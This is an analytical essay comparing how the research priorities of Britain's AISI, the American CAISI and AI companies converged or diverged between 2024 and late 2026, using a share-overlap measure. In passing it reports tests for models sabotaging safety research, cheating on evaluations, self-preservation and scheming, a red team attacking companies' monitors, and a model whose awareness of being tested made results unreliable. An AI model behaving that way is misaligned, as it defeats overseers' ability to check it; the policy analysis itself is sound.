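Public grants for alignment are one sign that governments have taken up subjects that companies already research. Between 2024 and late 2026, the priorities of Britain's AISI moved noticeably closer to those of the companies, mostly because it added research on alignment, control and oversight to its testing. The companies also moved somewhat closer to governments by giving testing a higher priority. The American centre signed agreements with more companies over the same period but narrowed the range of subjects it studies, so its research priorities probably moved further from theirs.

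### Measuring overlap

Two groups converge if they divide their research between subjects more similarly than before. To put a number on this, take the smaller of the two groups' shares in each research area and add the results:

**overlap = sum of min(government share, company share) over all areas**

The overlap is 100% if both divide their work identically and 0% if they have no subject in common. Suppose a government spends 60% of its effort on evaluation, 30% on misuse and 10% on alignment, while a company spends 20%, 20% and 60%. The smaller shares for each subject are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to an overlap of 50%.

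The table shows three ways in which this invented overlap could rise to 70%. Shares are in the order evaluation, misuse, alignment.

| What changes | Government | Company | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60, 30, 10 | 20, 20, 60 | 50% |
| The government moves 20 points from evaluation to alignment | 40, 30, 30 | 20, 20, 60 | 70% |
| The company moves 20 points from alignment to evaluation | 60, 30, 10 | 40, 20, 40 | 70% |
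| The government starts calling its deception tests "alignment" | 40, 30, 30 | 20, 20, 60 | 70% |

In the last row, nobody's work has changed. This is a risk with AI safety research because a test for deception fits under either evaluation or alignment. Broad categories cause a similar problem. If evaluation and alignment shared one heading, the overlap in the first row would be 90%.

The measure also doesn't account for total spending. If a government doubled its spending on every subject, it would do far more alignment research, but its overlap with the company would stay the same.

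### Where each side stood in 2024

AISI began 2024 with the plan set out in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers.

Loss of control was already one of the plan's four subjects for early evaluations, alongside misuse, effects on society, and the strength of safeguards. Ministers also accepted that evaluations would not be enough, and said AISI could explore promising new ways to make AI safer that others had neglected. But their examples were quite different from the work of company alignment teams. They included studying how training on AI-generated data affects models, and stopping personalised assistants from trapping people in filter bubbles.

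AISI was also still small. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from February 2024, reports two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. Irving recalled that most of AISI's technical work that April was evaluation.

The US AI Safety Institute had a broader role in 2024 than its successor has now. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview by the Washington think tank CSIS, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its work as testing, guidance and research. Her examples of open research questions included how models work, why they produce some of their outputs, and which safeguards are most effective. The first two are close to interpretability.

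Kelly's interviewer asked why a standards agency needed to do fundamental research. She replied that the research would feed into the institute's guidance and tests, just as NIST's earlier work on AI had fed into its framework for managing AI risks. She also argued that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to innovation. So the American institute was defending its work on economic grounds before the Trump administration put "innovation" in its mandate.

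The best evidence of the companies' priorities is the count by Delaney and colleagues, in which papers on alignment and scalable oversight, broadly defined, far outnumbered those on evaluations. But according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with 11 countries in November 2023 to collaborate on safety evaluations. The companies had therefore committed to evaluation before it took up much of their published research.

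The next table compares the two governments' plans with their positions in late 2026. It uses the same labels as the earlier tables.

| Research area | AISI, first plan | AISI, late 2026 | US institute, 2024 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Own item | Own item | Own item | Own item |
| Standards | Part | Own item | Own item | Own item |
| Safeguards against misuse | Own item | Own item | Own item | Part |
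| Alignment | Part | Own item | Absent | Absent |
| Interpretability | Absent | Part | Part | Absent |
| Scalable oversight | Absent | Own item | Absent | Absent |
| Effects on society | Own item | Own item | Part | Part |

AISI's list has grown, while the American institute's has shrunk. The 2024 American entry for interpretability is generous, since it depends on two questions in an interview and the institute published nothing on the subject. Safeguards are a separate item that year because the institute had just issued draft guidance on preventing misuse, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices.

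### How far AISI moved

AISI's published research is a better test of its priorities than its plans, because plans are easier to produce. Its blog has 12 posts about its own research from 2024 and 31 from January to late October 2026. These counts exclude posts about partnerships, grants, events, other groups' work and the institute's own security. The table sorts the posts by subject and compares them with the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. It combines some research areas because their count did.

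| Research area | Companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | AISI, 2024 | AISI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and standards | 11% | 83% | 58–71% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Alignment and oversight | 50% | 8% | 13–26% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Effects on society | 0% | 8% | 6% |
| **Overlap with companies** | – | **20%** | **34–47%** |

The 2026 figures are ranges because four posts could count as either evaluations or alignment research. The posts describe tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, act against users' intentions, cheat on evaluations, or attack other people's software without permission. The overlap is 34% if they count as evaluations, based on their method, and 47% if they count as alignment research, based on their subject.

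The figures are rough because a blog post can describe a week's work or a year's, and removing just one post, about safety cases for loss of control, would lower the 2024 overlap to 11%. Delaney and colleagues also left research on society out of their count, so the companies' zero in that category means little. But the overlap rose under both ways of sorting the four ambiguous posts, so a change of labels can't explain the whole increase.

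The table compares AISI with the same company shares in both years, so the rise comes entirely from changes at AISI. As it grew, AISI added new subjects and also increased its posts on evaluation and standards from 10 to at least 18.

The research has also changed. In July 2026, AISI described how its Control Red Team attacks the monitors that AI companies use on their internal systems. There was no such work to publish in 2024. AISI also studied how the wording of a question affects sycophancy, which Anthropic's automated researchers tried to reduce in small models.

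AISI and the companies now have the most in common on oversight. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report that draws on 25 expert interviews and covers checking models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. AISI now calls this a priority research area, and monitoring models' reasoning has also been central to OpenAI's approach.

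Losing alignment researchers to Resolution may slow AISI's theoretical work, but this matters less for the comparison because the companies do little theory. AISI and the companies differ more on interpretability, which the companies emphasize. AISI began a project in 2025 on using models' internal activity to help control them, but none of the 31 posts from 2026 is mainly about interpretability.

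AISI also moved away from some academics when the government removed bias and discrimination from the institute's focus. Its first plan had included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Universities publish much more on bias than companies do, so the change probably brought AISI's agenda closer to the companies'.

### How far the companies moved

Companies now base important decisions about releasing models on evaluations. Pachocki's emphasis on testing whether alignment worked would have fit a government institute's priorities in 2024.

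AI companies have also brought in more outside testers. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, December 2025) describes how Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode tested Google DeepMind's models, including Gemini 3. OpenAI went further in November 2026 by letting four organisations assess its work from inside the company.

Companies have also tested one another's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own alignment and safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested for sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. OpenAI's tests covered areas including jailbreaks, hallucinations and scheming. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models to keep them from interfering with the other's tests.

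This exercise resembles what AISI does and gave each company an expert critic, but it is a weaker check than a government's. The models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release, and each company could decide whether to take part again. A rival also has commercial reasons to be harsh, or to be lenient in the hope of similar treatment.

How much these changes raise the overlap depends on how much research effort they take. Both government bodies spend a far larger share on evaluation than companies did in 2024, so every percentage point that companies move from alignment to evaluation adds about a point to the overlap with CAISSI. If companies' share for evaluation had doubled from 11% to 22%, their overlap with CAISSI would have doubled too, without any change in Washington. (The sum for AISI is almost the same, because it still devotes a smaller share to alignment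 than the companies do.)

Some of the apparent shift in companies' priorities may be a change in what they publish. Before 2024 they were already running tests and reporting them in the documents released with each model, but a count of papers excludes those documents. As regulators and customers began asking for evidence, companies had more reason to publish tests they might once have kept private.

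### What the agreements show

Government institutes and companies have signed more agreements with each other since 2024, but an agreement does not always mean that their priorities have converged. A testing agreement can help them specialise, because if a government tests a model for chemical weapons risks, the company can work on something else. Their priorities may then diverge even as they cooperate more. Joint research is better evidence of convergence because both sides work on the same question.

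The American agreements are mainly about testing. By May 2026 they covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

CAISI's agreements with AI developers give the government a lot of access, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

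Britain has moved from testing towards joint research. AISI had tested Google DeepMind's models since November 2023, and the two signed a research agreement in December 2025. Isaac and Larter describe it as a broadening from testing to "more foundational" research, with shared access to the company's models, data and ideas. They list three subjects:

- monitoring models' chains of thought
- social and emotional effects, including models that follow instructions correctly but still harm the user's wellbeing
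- AI's effects on the economy, which the partners will study by having AI attempt simulated work tasks

AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions only the first and third as initial areas, though this difference may only reflect how each side wrote its announcement. Either way, the partners agreed to study effects on society as well as alignment, so Google DeepMind was also moving towards a subject that AISI already covered. Google DeepMind's main safety plan, published earlier that year, had left out most questions about these effects.

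The chain-of-thought research grew out of earlier cooperation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers can watch models' written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but that this opportunity may be fragile. It asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. Isaac and Larter describe the work as a collaboration between Google DeepMind, AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A government institute and three competing companies thus publicly agreed on a research problem and on what to do about it.

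The research agreement is part of a wider partnership set out in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which also covers scientific research and the government's plans for using AI. Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation* notes that the memorandum is not legally binding, so either side could let the joint work lapse.

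AISI and CAISI both announced agreements with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, which allows a direct comparison. AISI's agreement covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on making society more resilient. CAISI's covers tests and security research. The two governments wanted much the same testing from Microsoft, but only the British announcement included effects on society.

### Why the American centre moved away

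CAISI works more closely with companies than its predecessor did in 2024, but on a narrower range of questions, mainly because its mandate changed. The predecessor, led by Kelly, planned to study how models work, whereas the 2026 agreements are about national security and what NIST calls "the state of international AI competition". Company safety teams do not treat tracking foreign competitors as safety research.

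The evaluations it publishes have changed in the same direction. In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026, NIST published evaluations of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and a joint evaluation with AISI of a fourth, Kimi K3.

This exaggerates the change in the centre's work, because most of its 40-odd evaluations are not public. The unreleased models probably came from the American companies it has agreements with, and its tests of those models may closely resemble the companies' own tests. Outsiders can see the divergence in the centre's publications but cannot tell how far it extends to the unpublished evaluations.

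The centre has published too little to calculate a meaningful percentage for each year. Almost everything it released in either period falls under evaluation or standards, which would put its overlap with the companies' 2024 research at about 11%. By this measure the overlap did not change, but the measure can't detect a change of subject within evaluation. A test of whether a Chinese model repeats Communist Party talking points and a test of whether an American model deceives its developers both count as evaluation.

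Two of the centre's newest documents, however, suggest convergence. Its draft guidance on uplift covers a type of study that companies have run on biological risks for years. Its advice on incidents during training and evaluation addresses a problem that both OpenAI and AISI have had.

US policy as a whole may have diverged from company priorities less than CAISI has. The White House's 2025 plan asked DARPA to research interpretability and control. If DARPA does this research, the US government's priorities could move closer to the companies' while CAISI's stay the same.

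### The two Singapore reports

The Singapore Consensus might seem the best evidence that priorities have converged. Researchers from governments, companies and universities met in Singapore in April 2025 and May 2026, and produced a shared list of research priorities each time.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Participants | More than 100 | More than 100 |
| Members of the organising committee | 8 | 14 |
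| Main research areas | 3 | 4 |
| Separate section on metrology | Yes | No |
| Companion report on AI agents | No | Yes |

All eight committee members listed in the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) worked at universities or academic institutes. They stayed on in 2026, when six others joined, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and an official from the Singaporean agency that regulates media and digital technology. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were represented among the contributors in both years, and staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group joined in 2026.

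AISI, the EU AI Office and the Japanese and South Korean institutes had staff at both meetings. Neither list of contributors shows anyone working for the American centre, under any of its names. Its absence matters a lot if the reports are meant to show what governments agree on.

#### What changed

The first report briefly covered research on making society more resilient in its section on controlling systems after release. The second report made it a fourth main area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The new area covers monitoring AI use across society, responding to incidents, and identifying AI agents. This brings the list of main areas closer to what governments fund, such as cyber defence and biosecurity in Britain.

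The 2026 report also gave more attention to misuse and to open-weight models, which it estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It newly emphasized AI that resists testing or oversight, which both AISI and the companies work on. As an example, it described Apollo Research's test of a Claude 4.6 model. The model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the test results were not reliable evidence of alignment.

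The companion report responds more to companies' needs. It sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it. Developers contributed their own practices, and the report presents doubts about agents' reliability as both a danger and an obstacle to selling them.

The 2026 report has no separate section on metrology, which is odd because the governments' own network put "measurement" in its name during the same period. The 2025 section described AI tests as lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision. The 2026 report still discusses these problems under the general heading of evaluations, so the contributors probably reorganised the subject rather than lost interest in it.

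#### What remained in dispute

The 2025 contributors disagreed about how likely loss of control was. Citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by dozens of governments, they noted that some experts considered it implausible within the next several years and others considered it likely. They did agree that AI at the time could not cause it. A year later, the second report described models' ability to undermine control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of worse problems.

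They also noted that people define alignment in incompatible ways. Many definitions refer to an AI's goals and values, but scientists don't know whether today's systems have coherent ones. Most research therefore tries to make systems behave as intended. A minister and a company researcher could both call alignment a priority while having different projects in mind.

#### Why the reports say little about budgets

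The agreement partly resulted from how the organisers wrote the report and whom they invited. They drafted the first report from existing agendas, including those of AISI, NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and then revised it to reflect "points of broad consensus". Invited researchers who care enough about AI safety to attend a meeting in Singapore are more likely to agree with one another than the officials and ministers who did not attend.

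Contributors to the 2025 report spoke for themselves, not their employers, so an AISI researcher could support more work on formal verification without committing the British government to fund it.

Most importantly, the reports identify urgent topics without having to divide a fixed sum between them. Suppose a government and a company endorse the same four research areas, but the government spends 70% of its budget on the first and the company spends 70% on the second, with each spending 10% on each of its other three areas. Their budget shares would overlap by only 40%, even though their lists are identical.

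Britain comes close to this in practice. AISI staff contributed to both reports, which give alignment and control a prominent place, but the government's £600 million package of October 2026 included no item specifically for alignment.
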